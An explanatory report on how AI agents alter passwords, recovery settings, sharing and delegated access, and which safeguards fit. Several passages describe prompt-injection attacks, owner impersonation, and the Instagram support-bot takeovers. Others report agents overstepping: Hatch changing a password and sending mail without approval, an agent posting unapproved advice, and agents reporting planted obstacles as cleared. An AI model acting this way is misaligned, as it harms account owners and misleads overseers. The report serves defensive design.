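# Rules for AI agents that touch credentials, permissions and account settings

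## Access settings, credentials and computer-use agents

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software for a user through the screen, a browser or typed commands. The user gives it a task in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, types and opens pages much as the user would. It often works inside accounts the user has already logged in to, such as a mailbox, a file store or a company's servers. Those accounts also contain the passwords, backup addresses, sharing lists and access keys that control who can get in. An agent can change one of these while doing a different task, and the user may not notice.

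An access change is any change to who or what can log in to an account, recover it, see its data or act through it. Users want many of these changes, but unrequested ones cause problems. A change is unrequested if the user neither asked for nor approved it and the task did not require it. The companies that build agents and the services that host the accounts have to decide which access changes an agent may make alone, which it must ask about or report, and which it should be unable to make.

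### How an agent acts in a logged-in session

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model operates a computer only through a program that the developer runs. The model receives a screenshot and requests an action, such as a left click at certain coordinates or typing a string of text. The program carries out the request and sends back the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. This cycle repeats without the user until the model stops requesting actions or the program reaches a set limit. Some browser agents follow the same cycle but work from the text of the page instead of a picture of it.

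The model can also request several actions in one reply, such as clicks and typing, and so submit a whole settings form in a single turn. This is why Anthropic tells developers who want a human to approve consequential actions to put that check before each action. The company also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result, so a final message of "done" is weak evidence of the account's current state.

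To a website, an agent working in the user's browser looks like the user. When someone logs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request, and the site treats any request with that cookie as the user's own. An agent in the same browser sends the same cookie. Defences against forged requests don't stop the agent, because they check that a request came from the site's own form, and *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) points out that an agent loads and submits the genuine form. *Mind the Web* (2025), a security analysis of web agents, adds that agents built as browser extensions cannot read the browser's saved passwords but can use autofill to log in to other sites.

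Services have some ways to detect or stop agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a system with which a website can try to identify agents from the timing of their requests, the technical details of their connections and their behaviour on the page, such as mouse movements. *Mind the Web* proposes a protocol that would label actions taken by agents. A service can also ask for the password again before a sensitive change, which stops an agent that doesn't have the password but does little against one whose user supplied it. Even perfect detection would show only whether an agent made the change, not whether the user wanted it.

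### The vocabulary of access

Authentication means proving who one is. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as proving possession and control of one or more "authenticators" tied to an account, such as a password or a device that produces codes. A service that requires two different types of proof, such as a password and a code from the user's phone, uses multi-factor authentication, and people usually call the additional proof a second factor. Authorisation is the separate decision about what someone may do. A colleague who opens a shared folder with her own password has authenticated herself, but authorisation determines whether she may delete the files in it.

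In everyday use, a credential is anything that proves identity to a service, such as a password, one-time code, access token or API key. NIST defines the word more narrowly, as the record that binds an identity to an authenticator. The everyday sense is more useful for agents, because anyone who finds a password or key left in a file can use it to get into an account, whether or not it fits NIST's definition.

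Access tokens let people give an app access to an account without sharing their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind most "connect this app" screens, gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. If she gives the service her password, it can reach everything in her account while the password remains valid. She can end that access only by changing the password, which also locks out every other service that uses it. Under OAuth, she logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that represents a specific scope and duration of access.

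The scope of a credential or permission is the set of actions and resources it covers, which here is only reading her photos. Keeping scopes narrow and short-lived follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. An API key is a similar string that a program presents to use a service, and the key's scope can be a single function or an entire account.

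Recovery settings are the email address, phone number, backup code or contact that a locked-out user can use to regain access to an account. According to Google's *Set up recovery options*, the company also uses a recovery email address or phone number to warn the user of suspicious activity.

### Four kinds of access change

*Authentication changes* alter how people prove who they are. Examples include setting a new password, as Meta's agent did in one of the 2026 incidents, and switching off the second factor. Such a change can affect far more than one account. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent whose task was to set up one restricted account for remote login to a computer. It edited the configuration file and turned on password login for the whole system, a weaker method than the system had relied on.

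*Recovery changes* replace or remove the user's means of regaining access to an account. If an agent changes the backup email address, daily use stays the same, so the user doesn't find out until the password fails.

*Sharing changes* set who can see or edit particular data, through a person's role on a document or the visibility of a link. On Google Drive, every file in a folder inherits the folder's access settings, so an agent that shares a folder when it should have shared one file also shares every other file in it.

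*Delegated access* lets another program or address act for the account or receive its data. Examples include API keys, connected apps and mail forwarding rules. A less familiar example is a webhook, an address where a service sends notices of an account's events once the webhook is registered. An agent can therefore set up an ongoing export of data by submitting a single form.

A setting of one kind can have the effects of another. For example, a rule that forwards all of someone's mail is classed as delegated access, but if the mailbox receives password-reset codes for other accounts, whoever gets the forwarded mail can also recover those accounts.

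### Why these changes are harder to catch and undo

Most agent errors appear in the work itself, such as a wrong total in a spreadsheet or a wrong date on a ticket, where the user was already going to look. An access change is easier to miss because it appears on a settings page the user had no reason to open, and the finished task can still look perfect.

A change to access settings also outlasts the session. The clearest evidence comes from human attackers, who favour certain settings because they last. MITRE's *Email Collection* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, records that forwarding rules can keep supplying an intruder with a victim's mail after administrators have reset the password. CISA's *Identify and Remove Suspicious Email Forwarding Rules*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, gives the same warning. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent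 Grants* advises that neither a new password nor multi-factor authentication is effective against an app that a user has been tricked into approving, since the app is external to the organisation and holds its own permission, which somebody has to find and revoke. An agent that approves an app by mistake leaves the same kind of permission behind, and the user's natural reaction, changing the password, does not revoke it.

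Some access changes also take away the user's means of reversing them. A user who loses both the password and the recovery address may have no way back into the account. Services reduce this risk with notices and grace periods. Google, for example, may keep sending codes to the old recovery details for seven days after a change. But a notice helps only if the right person reads it. MITRE reports that a criminal group, Scattered Spider, redirected emails that warn users of suspicious activity. An agent that manages the user's inbox could cause a milder version of this problem without criminal intent, because it may be the only one to open the warning.

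These properties vary considerably in strength. A sharing mistake is often easy to reverse once someone notices it, but nobody can recall a copy a stranger has already downloaded.

### Sharing a budget with Ana

Suppose a user keeps a household budget on Google Drive and asks an agent to share it with Ana as a viewer. At least three actions will let Ana read the file. The permissions below follow Google's description of its roles.

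| What the agent does | What Ana can do | Who else can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Adds Ana as a viewer | Read the file and, unless the owner prevents it, download it | Nobody new |
| Opens the file to anyone with the link, as viewers | Read the file once she has the link | Anyone who obtains the link, without logging in |
| Adds Ana as an editor | Read, comment on and change the file; by default also share it and alter permissions | Nobody at first, then anyone Ana adds |

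Only the top row shows what the user asked for. The other two rows show access changes the user didn't request. The obvious check is whether Ana can open the budget, but she can in all three cases. Neither phoning her to ask nor running an automated test of only her read access would reveal the unrequested changes.

The wrong routes are also plausible. An agent that cannot find Ana's email address has a practical reason to use the link, which doesn't require one. Editor is in the same short menu as viewer, with only commenter between them. Someone has to compare the whole sharing list, including the entry for general access, with the request to tell the three outcomes apart.

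### Four causes of a wrong access change

The sharing list shows Ana as an editor whatever the cause, but the cause matters because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the automated checks in its coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a misaligned model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see the last of these in practice. For access changes, a more mundane cause can replace it on the list: a request from someone who does not own the account.

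An overeager action is one meant to help the user that goes beyond what the user authorised. The agent makes Ana an editor because people who receive budgets often need to correct them. In a more serious case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. The company finds such behaviour hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

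An agent may make an honest mistake by misjudging how far a change reaches, such as when it takes a shared resource for a private test copy. This is the sort of case Anthropic has in mind. The agent may also select the wrong entry in the role menu, since Anthropic notes that dropdown menus can be tricky for Claude to operate with the mouse.

The boundary with overeagerness is unclear. Jones and colleagues set aside slips such as clicking Delete instead of Save, because more capable models will make fewer of them. They consider the remote-login case worse because the agent deliberately changed the system-wide setting. But the agent did so after misreading an ambiguous instruction, so the case could fairly be classed either way. The distinction matters little to a user who now has password login enabled on every account.

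Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that the agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. In the budget example, somebody has typed into a cell that all reviewers need edit rights before the file is final. Hossen tested a similar case, in which the user asked for a summary of a page about a billing export. An attacker had added two sentences to the page, claiming that an "access review" was holding up the export and directing the reader to the approval button. The agent followed the link, approved an outside app's access to the account and reported that the obstacle had been cleared.

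Across this scenario and a similar one with webhooks, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 made the unauthorised change in all 73 runs without a defence. When a harmless note replaced the planted one, no agent attempted the change in 92 runs. The test service never required a password for approval, so the first result measures how readily these two models followed the planted text. A stricter service would have stopped some of the attempts. But in 49 of 53 runs of the approval scenario where the service did refuse, the agent's final summary listed approving the request as a next step for the user, and a user who trusted it would have completed the attack by hand.

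The remaining cause is a direct request with no hidden text. Ana asks the agent for edit rights and gets them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and control of a machine. The paper defines an agent's owner as the person who sets it up and can change or revoke its permissions, and a non-owner as anyone else who talks to it. The agents complied with most non-owner requests that did not look obviously suspicious, and one handed over a list of 124 emails.

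In another case, a researcher changed their display name to match the owner's. The agent detected the impersonation in the channel where the two had already been talking, because the researcher's account number had not changed. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory files on request and reassigned administrative access. These case studies were chosen because something went wrong, so they don't show how often agents fail. The most common safeguard is to have the agent describe its next action and wait for consent, but this doesn't protect the owner if the agent mistakes a stranger for the owner and asks the stranger for consent.

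## Two incidents at Meta

In 2026, two AI agents at Meta contributed to unwanted access changes. Hatch, a personal agent that staff were testing before its public release, changed the password on a tester's health-tracking account. The other agent, an internal tool, posted faulty technical advice on a staff forum. An employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours other employees could access data they weren't authorised to see.

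### The password change in the Hatch tests

In May 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta was building Hatch as a consumer version of OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their own email and files. Early versions reportedly came with reusable "skills" such as a fitness tracker and a travel planner, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Meta Trials Consumer AI Agent for Everyday Online Tasks*. It was therefore natural for a tester to connect a health-tracking account.

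Jyoti Mann reported the password change in a September article for The Information, *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent*. The article is behind a paywall, so this account relies on a summary in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, *Meta's internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (2026). According to the summary, Hatch changed the password on a staff member's health-tracking account on its own. It also sent an email without approval, although it had been told to get approval first. When one tester wanted a hotel room, Hatch moved the tester's Chase Travel points into a Hyatt account but didn't book the room. It steered another tester to a scam site. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, got Hatch to disclose a password just by sending a message to a mailbox it could read.

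Marlinspike's test belongs with the password change, because revealing a password changes who can log in even though every setting stays the same. The other three failures did not alter access to an account. The email still matters because Hatch sent it despite an explicit instruction to check with a person first, and a rule that exists only as an instruction to the model may fail in the same way.

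Shopifreaks does not report what task Hatch was doing when it changed the password or how the tester found out. Without knowing the task, it is hard to tell what went wrong. The site might have made users set a new password before logging in, in which case the task required the change and Hatch's mistake was not asking. Or Hatch might have failed to log in, clicked "forgot password" and used the reset link from a mailbox it could read. That would be an overeager action, since the tester had asked for help with a health tracker, not for a new password. Text planted on a page could also have caused the change.

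How the tester discovered the change would show how much harm it could have done. If Hatch reported the new password in its final message, the tester lost a minute or two, but if the tester found out only when the old password stopped working, they could have lost control of the account for weeks.

### What the logs can show

Testers' logs can show that a failure happened, but Shopifreaks has no count of the tasks that staff gave Hatch. The five failures could have come from a hundred tasks or a hundred thousand, so the failure rate is unknown. Journalists have reason to choose the most alarming entries, which would make the agent look worse than it was. The logs could just as easily understate its failures, because testers log only what they notice, and a changed password or sharing setting is easy to miss.

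News outlets also differ on the details of the same incident. In early 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had deleted some of her data. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the agent deleted emails against clear instructions and ignored her commands to stop. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), the agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Both outlets appear to be describing the same event, but the difference matters to anyone deciding which permissions to withhold from an agent.

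For Hatch, the finding is that an agent with the kind of access consumers will give it changed a password on its own at least once, if Mann's article and the summary of it are accurate. That is enough reason to have a rule for password changes, but it doesn't show how many prompts or how much inconvenience the rule is worth.

### Passwords in the released product

Meta released Hatch to the public as Muse on 8 September 2026, two days after the Shopifreaks summary appeared. The most direct reply to the reported failures came from an unnamed person familiar with the work, who said, according to Shopifreaks, that they all predate the current safety layer. That layer has a "hard gate" that pauses the agent for the user's approval before it sends mail, opens a browser or connects to a network.

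Meta's on-the-record account was more general. Sheasha, a vice president at Meta's AI division, confirms in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that Hatch is the internal name for Muse. He writes that early on, staff gave it their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, and that this "didn't always work out as planned". He expects Muse to keep making mistakes, though fewer and less damaging ones. Meta offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

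Muse runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that serves a single user. The agent and its tools run in a sealed-off part of the machine. The security services run outside it because the agent has to read untrusted material, such as web pages and incoming mail. One of these services, Sentinel, controls everything the agent sends out, and the agent cannot override it. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and prompts the user if it finds none. Axios reports that Sentinel can also block an action outright.

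Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Passwords go into secure storage, including any that a person types into the browser. This is a good defence against Marlinspike's trick, since an agent can't reveal a password it never received. But it doesn't protect a password in an old email that is still in the mailbox.

Secure storage does much less to prevent a password change. An agent that can log in with a hidden password can usually open the settings page too. Requiring the current password again won't stop the agent if the storage service fills it in whenever a site requests it. The agent might also make up the new password, and would then know a working credential for the account, which the storage was supposed to prevent.

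The remaining protection is user approval. Meta promises that Muse will check with the user before sensitive actions and gives two examples, sending an email and making a purchase. The announcement doesn't mention changing a password, a recovery setting or a sharing setting. Sentinel may well treat these changes as sensitive, but Meta hasn't published a commitment that it will.

Much depends on how Sentinel interprets approvals the user has already given. A standing permission is a saved approval that lets later actions of the same kind proceed without a prompt. Meta's executives told Axios, reasonably, that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which undermines the safeguard. Muse therefore lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them, and users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period.

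The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same kind of action. A user who lets Muse make changes in a health tracker is probably thinking of recording a run or correcting a weight, but setting a new password is also a change there. If the saved permission covers the whole site, Sentinel will find a matching policy and the user will see no prompt. A gate that requires approval before the agent opens a browser has a similar weakness, because the user approves the visit before anyone knows it will lead to the password form.

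### A rule for the password change

To prevent the Hatch incident, a rule would have to apply to the password form itself. Before a new password takes effect, the agent would have to name the account and the change and get the user's fresh consent, whatever standing permissions exist. The rule would apply whether the agent was overeager, was following a planted instruction, or was using a site that forces a new password, in which case the user would simply agree.

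Software outside the model has to enforce the pause, as the unapproved email showed. Sentinel is well placed to do this because the agent's traffic already passes through it, but it would need to distinguish password forms from the other forms an agent submits. A stricter rule would hand the step over to the user, as OpenAI's does for passwords. Few people change passwords often enough for either rule to cause the prompt fatigue that worries Meta.

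Giving the agent less access would also have worked. Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former security chief, advises people who try these products to "start narrow" and extend access only as they come to trust the agent. In The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026), he recalls booking a rental car through an agent without giving it access to his Avis account. A tester who only wanted Hatch to read step counts could have given it a read-only access token, which can't open a password page. But this requires the health-tracking service to offer such tokens, and an agent that works through a logged-in browser can also reach the settings page.

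Rules about reporting apply only after the change. Meta gives Muse's users a complete audit trail of what the agent has done and what it plans to do. A tester could have found the password change there if they had a reason to look. A chat message sent as soon as the change took effect would be harder to miss.

It is too early to know how well the released version works. The News International also reports that Muse sent unsolicited emails and tried to sabotage another application the same user was building. The article says this happened "in testing and at least one instance" and gives no source, so the safety layer may have failed or not yet existed.

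### The forum post of March 2026

The other incident happened six months earlier. Mann also reported it in The Information, drawing on internal Meta communications and an incident report. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse it. The agent did so and then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

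The employee who had asked the question acted on the answer, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). This set off what The Decoder calls a chain reaction, and for nearly two hours employees without authorisation could access systems with sensitive company and user data. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its severity scale.

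A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident to The Information and said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder reports that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made data public. Meta said the agent took no action beyond answering a question.

The evidence for this incident is firmer than for the Hatch failures, because Meta confirmed it publicly and assigned the severity rating itself. But it is a single case. Staff may have followed thousands of good answers from the same tool, and Mann's article would have had no reason to mention them. Meta's assurance about user data covers only what people did with the access. They still had that access, in an incident Meta rated Sev 1.

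The agent's only unauthorised step was to publish an answer that the engineer had wanted to read privately. This is a fairly ordinary overeager action, though headlines called the agent "rogue", which suggests that it broke into something. Posting a correct answer without permission would have been a minor breach of etiquette, but this answer was wrong, and *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (Bonifield, 2026) attributes the exposure to its inaccurate technical advice.

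### Whether rules should cover advice

A rule that covers only the agent's own clicks and commands would not have applied to the forum incident, because a person made the change. The agent would not have had to ask for confirmation before the permission change or hand the step to a human.

The simplest rule that might have helped is to require an agent to get its user's approval before it posts anything to other people. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* notes that the engineer had not directed the agent to post. Under this rule, the engineer would have read the answer first and perhaps caught the error. But the engineer had asked an agent for the analysis and might have found the answer convincing. The rule also doesn't help when the person who asks the agent is the one who acts on the answer, as is normal for someone using an agent at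 home.

Labelling the post did not prevent the incident either. The Decoder reports that the post was labelled as AI-generated, but the employee followed it anyway. Readers can learn from such a label that an AI wrote the post, but not what will happen if they follow the instructions.

Roval AI's *The confused deputy problem*, a vendor's analysis of the incident, goes further. It proposes that an agent should need a second person's approval even to suggest a permissions change that widens access, so the rule would also cover advice. Roval AI also blames the access that agents inherit from their users, which is less persuasive here. By Meta's account, the agent used its access only to post an answer, so giving it narrower credentials would not have stopped the employee from making the change.

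There are good reasons to hesitate before regulating advice. One, implied by Meta's reply, is that the employee was free to check the answer or ignore it. People also get bad instructions from manuals and colleagues. And much useful advice widens access, including the answer to "How do I share this folder with my team?" An agent that needed a second person's approval to answer that would be of little use in an office. At home there is often no second person, and Sullivan similarly observes that consumers have no security team to step in for them.

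The case for rules that cover agents' advice gets stronger as companies restrict what agents can do. When a hand-off rule makes the user enter the new password or press the approval button, the user still relies on the agent's explanation of why the step is necessary. In Hossen's experiment, agents that a service had blocked from approving an outside app usually recommended that the user approve it. If a company regulates only actions, the same access changes could therefore still happen, made by users who believed they were following sound instructions.

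A lighter rule would avoid most of the objections. An agent could answer questions about access freely, but whenever it recommended a change, it would have to state who would gain or lose access and how to reverse the change. This would add a sentence to the agent's answer about the shared folder. In the forum case, it might have prompted the employee to ask why a technical fix would open user data to other engineers.

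The rule has a serious weakness, though, because it works only if the agent knows what its advice will do. The agent at Meta was wrong about the technical question and may not have realised that access was involved. The Decoder's account doesn't identify the setting or command the employee changed, so the instruction may have looked unrelated to permissions. Roval AI's proposal has the same problem, since nobody will ask for a second approval of a change that looks harmless.

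For this reason the more dependable safeguard is in the system that carries out the change. It can compare who has access before and after, and hold any change that lets in a large new group until another person reviews it. If holding changes is impractical, the system can send an immediate alert, which could have shortened the two hours of exposure. The check works the same way whether the instruction came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual. Meta could build it because it runs the systems that its employees exposed. For the health-tracking account, the company that runs the health tracker would have to build the equivalent check, and it may not know that an agent is using the account.

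## Instagram's support assistant and changes to account recovery

A company that hosts accounts can check every access change, whoever asks for it, but Instagram's check failed in spring 2026. For about six weeks, people could get Meta's AI support assistant to send a password reset to an email address that had no connection to the account. Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026).

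Instagram's support assistant acts on Meta's behalf and changes accounts through the company's own systems, so it is not a computer-use agent. But it could start authentication and recovery changes without a human's approval, and it did so for people who didn't own the accounts. The aftermath also shows how much of an account takeover a company can undo.

### Six weeks of takeovers

Meta previewed the assistant in December 2025. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it was rolling out the assistant on Facebook and Instagram to resolve account problems "from start to finish", typically answering in under five seconds. The assistant could reset passwords and manage privacy settings, on Facebook first and later on Instagram. In the US and Canada, it had also begun to help some people who couldn't log in. Helping them is harder because, unlike logged-in users, they haven't already given the site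 some proof of identity.

Many users needed help with account recovery. According to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, recovering a locked Instagram account, especially a valuable one, could previously take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system.

On 31 May, according to Krebs, word spread on the messaging app Telegram that the assistant would add an email address to an existing account. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* broke the story the next day and linked the hackers' claims to takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Intruders briefly defaced the two government accounts with pro-Iranian images. They also took short account names, which collectors buy and which could allegedly be resold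 for more than half a million dollars in total. Meta agrees that someone broke into the Obama White House account but disputes that they used the assistant, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

The assistant did not check whether the requester owned the Instagram account. It sent a code to an address supplied in the chat, and the code proved only that the requester could read mail at that address.

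Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, counts 37 people affected in that state. They had no second factor, someone had reset their passwords through the tool, and an intruder had probably accessed their accounts. Meta calls the figure an upper bound because some of the logins may have been the owners' own. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, its total of 20,225 leaves out people whose passwords were reset but whose second factor kept the intruder out, so there may have been more unrequested password changes than takeovers.

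The start date is less certain than the total. Meta dates the abuse from 17 April, but *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) relays 404 Media's finding that Telegram messages described the flaw as several months old. Meta has the server records, which are better evidence than messages from people who trade in stolen accounts. However, Meta noticed the abuse only on 31 May, so the accuracy of its date depends on how thoroughly it searched afterwards.

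Meta had been confident that AI could detect account takeovers. Its March announcement described early tests in which an AI system prevented one after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A human reviewer might have thought that combination harmless. Meta was still testing the system, so its failure to stop the Instagram takeovers doesn't prove that it works badly. But such a system reacts only after someone has changed the password, while an ownership check takes place before the change.

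### Meta's explanation and repairs

Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. On Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web. Meta wrote in its letter of 5 June that it had disabled the tool and cancelled all outstanding reset links on 31 May, the day it discovered the abuse.

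These reports may be compatible. Someone who lost an account on Saturday might not have tried to log in until Tuesday, and people selling stolen account names benefit if others believe they can still get more. But a takeover that began on Tuesday would mean Meta hadn't fully closed the route.

In its letter, Meta calls the tool "High Touch Support" and says it "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta blames a bug in a separate part of the code that should have compared the address from the chat with the address on the account. Instead of rejecting an address that didn't match, the system sent a reset link to it.

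Meta's account mentions only a link sent to an outside address, whereas 404 Media and Krebs describe an assistant that linked the new address to the account. The difference matters to the owner because a reset link stops working once it is cancelled, but a new address on the account is a recovery setting that the intruder can use to get back in after the owner changes the password. An intruder who had logged in could also have added an address by hand. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), dated 12 June, sensibly tells affected users to look for recent changes to their email addresses and phone numbers.

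Reports also conflict over whether a second factor protected accounts. Meta says the intruder could log in only if the owner hadn't enabled one. The hackers who released the video said the same, and Krebs concludes that even codes sent by text message, the weakest option Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack. Tangermann, however, writes that the new email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication. Meta and the hackers have little reason to coordinate their stories, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that a second factor did protect accounts. Tangermann may have meant the emailed code.

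To return the accounts, Meta required every potentially affected user to pass a security check before logging in and to set a new password through a verified channel. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems across its platforms. By 12 June it was telling users it had fixed the bug. An undated Meta product page advertises an assistant, "now on Facebook and coming soon to Instagram", that can reset passwords, change contact information and help people regain access. The page doesn't mention the incident or whether the disabled tool has returned.

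### Persuasion or authority

Security experts disagree about whether this was prompt injection. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* cites experts who say it was, and recalls an earlier case in which someone tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Simon Willison (2026), the developer who coined the term, thinks this case hardly qualifies. He thinks Meta's mistake was to connect its support system to a chatbot that could "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process".

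Willison's reading fits the facts better. The attacker was the assistant's user and openly asked for a service that Meta had built it to provide, rather than hiding instructions in material it read. The case is closer to Ana asking the budget owner's agent for edit rights.

The disagreement matters because the two diagnoses call for different fixes. If the problem was that people could talk the assistant into things, Meta should train it to be more suspicious and filter what it reads. But if the problem was the assistant's authority, the ownership check should be in software that the conversation can't influence. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift took the second view, telling Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

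Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) describes the problem as a "confused deputy", a term from the 1980s for a program that exercises its authority for someone who lacks it. The usual remedy is to check the authority of whoever is asking, however reasonable the request sounds.

Meta's explanation supports this diagnosis, though the company uses it to defend the tool. If ordinary code was supposed to reject unknown addresses, the assistant could have agreed to every request without doing harm, as long as that code worked. In that case, a basic test before launch should have exposed the bug: request a reset at an unrelated address and check whether the system refuses.

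In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) expects that Meta has blocked this tactic, but says that there are many others and that nobody can block them as a class. He concludes that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for account recovery.

That conclusion is right for a chatbot that decides who owns an account, but less convincing for one that only passes the request on. In a comment under Schneier's post, a reader sketches such a design, in which the reset function sends mail only to addresses already on the account and the assistant never handles the reset codes. A user who manipulated this assistant could at most send the owner an unwanted email.

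A system that sends recovery messages only to known addresses can't help people who have lost their old mailbox, which probably explains some of the appeal of a more flexible assistant. To help them, someone has to accept other evidence of ownership, which attackers can fake. Malwarebytes reports that attackers apparently got past Instagram's stricter checks with deepfake videos made from the victims' photos.

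Human staff would not have fully solved the problem either. The Next Web claims that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity, but it also mentions that thieves used to bribe telecom employees to move victims' phone numbers. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs that attackers can manipulate chatbots much as they manipulate support staff. But a working trick can spread much faster through an assistant that answers in seconds at any hour, whereas a dishonest employee can handle only so many accounts in a day.

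### How far an access change can be undone

Meta could give people their accounts back, but intruders had already had time to read them. Calling an access change "reversible" hides this exposure. It helps to ask whether anyone can restore the old value, who can do it, and what can happen before they do.

| Access change | Can anyone restore the old value? | Who can do it? | What can happen first? |
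|---|---|---|---|
| An agent opens a file to anyone with the link | Yes, by closing the link | The owner, or an editor with sharing rights | Strangers read and copy the file |
| An agent sets a new password | In effect yes, by setting another | The owner, if recovery still works; otherwise the service | Anyone who knows the new password uses the account |
| An agent replaces the recovery email | Yes | The owner while still able to log in; after that, perhaps only the service | Whoever reads the new address resets the password |
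| An agent leaks an API key | No, but someone can revoke the key and issue another | Whoever administers the key | Anyone who has the key uses everything in its scope |

The sharing link is the easiest to fix, and the owner can do it alone. But people can use the link without logging in, so the owner may never find out who opened the file while it was public.

The harm from losing control of a password depends largely on who can restore access. Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that it took her five to ten minutes to get her Instagram account back. Other victims, who had lost control of the same kind of setting on the same service, told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. A user deciding whether to give an agent access to a password page should consider how good the service's support is, though few people know this until they need it.

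If someone replaces an account's recovery email, the owner can correct it in a minute as long as the password still works. If someone has also changed the password, the service has to decide which of two claimants is the owner. Instagram's recovery system had to make that decision and got it wrong. An agent that changes both settings in one task, even with good intentions, can leave its user dependent on such a decision.

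A leaked key is different because no setting has changed. When Anthropic's agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal cluster, the account's settings page would have looked the same before and after. Nobody can make a key secret again once others have seen it, so the administrator has to revoke it. Revoking it breaks every program that still uses it, so people may hesitate to act on suspicion alone.

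In all four cases, restoring the setting does not retrieve data that someone has already copied. According to Meta's letter, an intruder on Instagram could have seen contact details, dates of birth, posts, account activity and direct messages, but the company doesn't know what, if anything, the intruders looked at. Changing the password doesn't reveal this either, so the owner may have to assume they saw everything. The intruders may also have read direct messages written by other people, whom Meta's count would not include because they didn't lose their own accounts.

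An intruder who takes over an Instagram account can also gain access to accounts connected to it. Meta warned that this might have happened with connected Facebook and Threads accounts, and it secured those accounts separately. Resetting only the Instagram password may therefore leave the intruder with access to the others.

Restoring an old value also requires knowing what it was. If an agent removes six people from a sharing list and the service keeps no history, the owner has to rebuild the list from memory. An agent should therefore record a sharing list, forwarding address or recovery contact before changing it. Passwords and keys are an exception, because a written copy would be one more credential that could leak.

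### Delays before a change takes effect

Services already protect people against thieves who hold a working device or session. Services designed these protections for humans, but an agent in a logged-in browser has some of the same advantages as such a thief.

Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a defence against someone who has both the phone and its passcode. When the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, a user who wants to change the Apple Account password must pass a Face ID or Touch ID check, wait one hour, and pass the check again. The wait, which Apple calls a "Security Delay", also applies to changing the phone's passcode, adding or removing a recovery contact or trusted device, and turning off the protection itself. During that hour the owner can mark the phone as lost and secure the account.

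An agent couldn't finish the password change alone, because it can't present a face or a fingerprint. Deleting a warning wouldn't help it either, because the password stays the same unless a person comes back after an hour. The delay also gives some protection against bad advice, since a user persuaded by an agent to approve a change has an hour to question whether the change is necessary.

Apple's default setting is less well suited to agents because the delay doesn't apply in familiar places, where the passcode is enough, and people are likely to use an agent mostly at home or at work. They can choose "Always" in the settings to require the delay everywhere. A separate restriction may be more useful against a browser agent. People with the protection turned on can't update these security settings on Apple's account website, so the agent has no web form to submit.

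A delay that slows a thief can also slow an owner who discovers an intruder and wants to change the password at once. Apple reduces this problem by ending the delay early in some cases when the phone reaches a familiar place.

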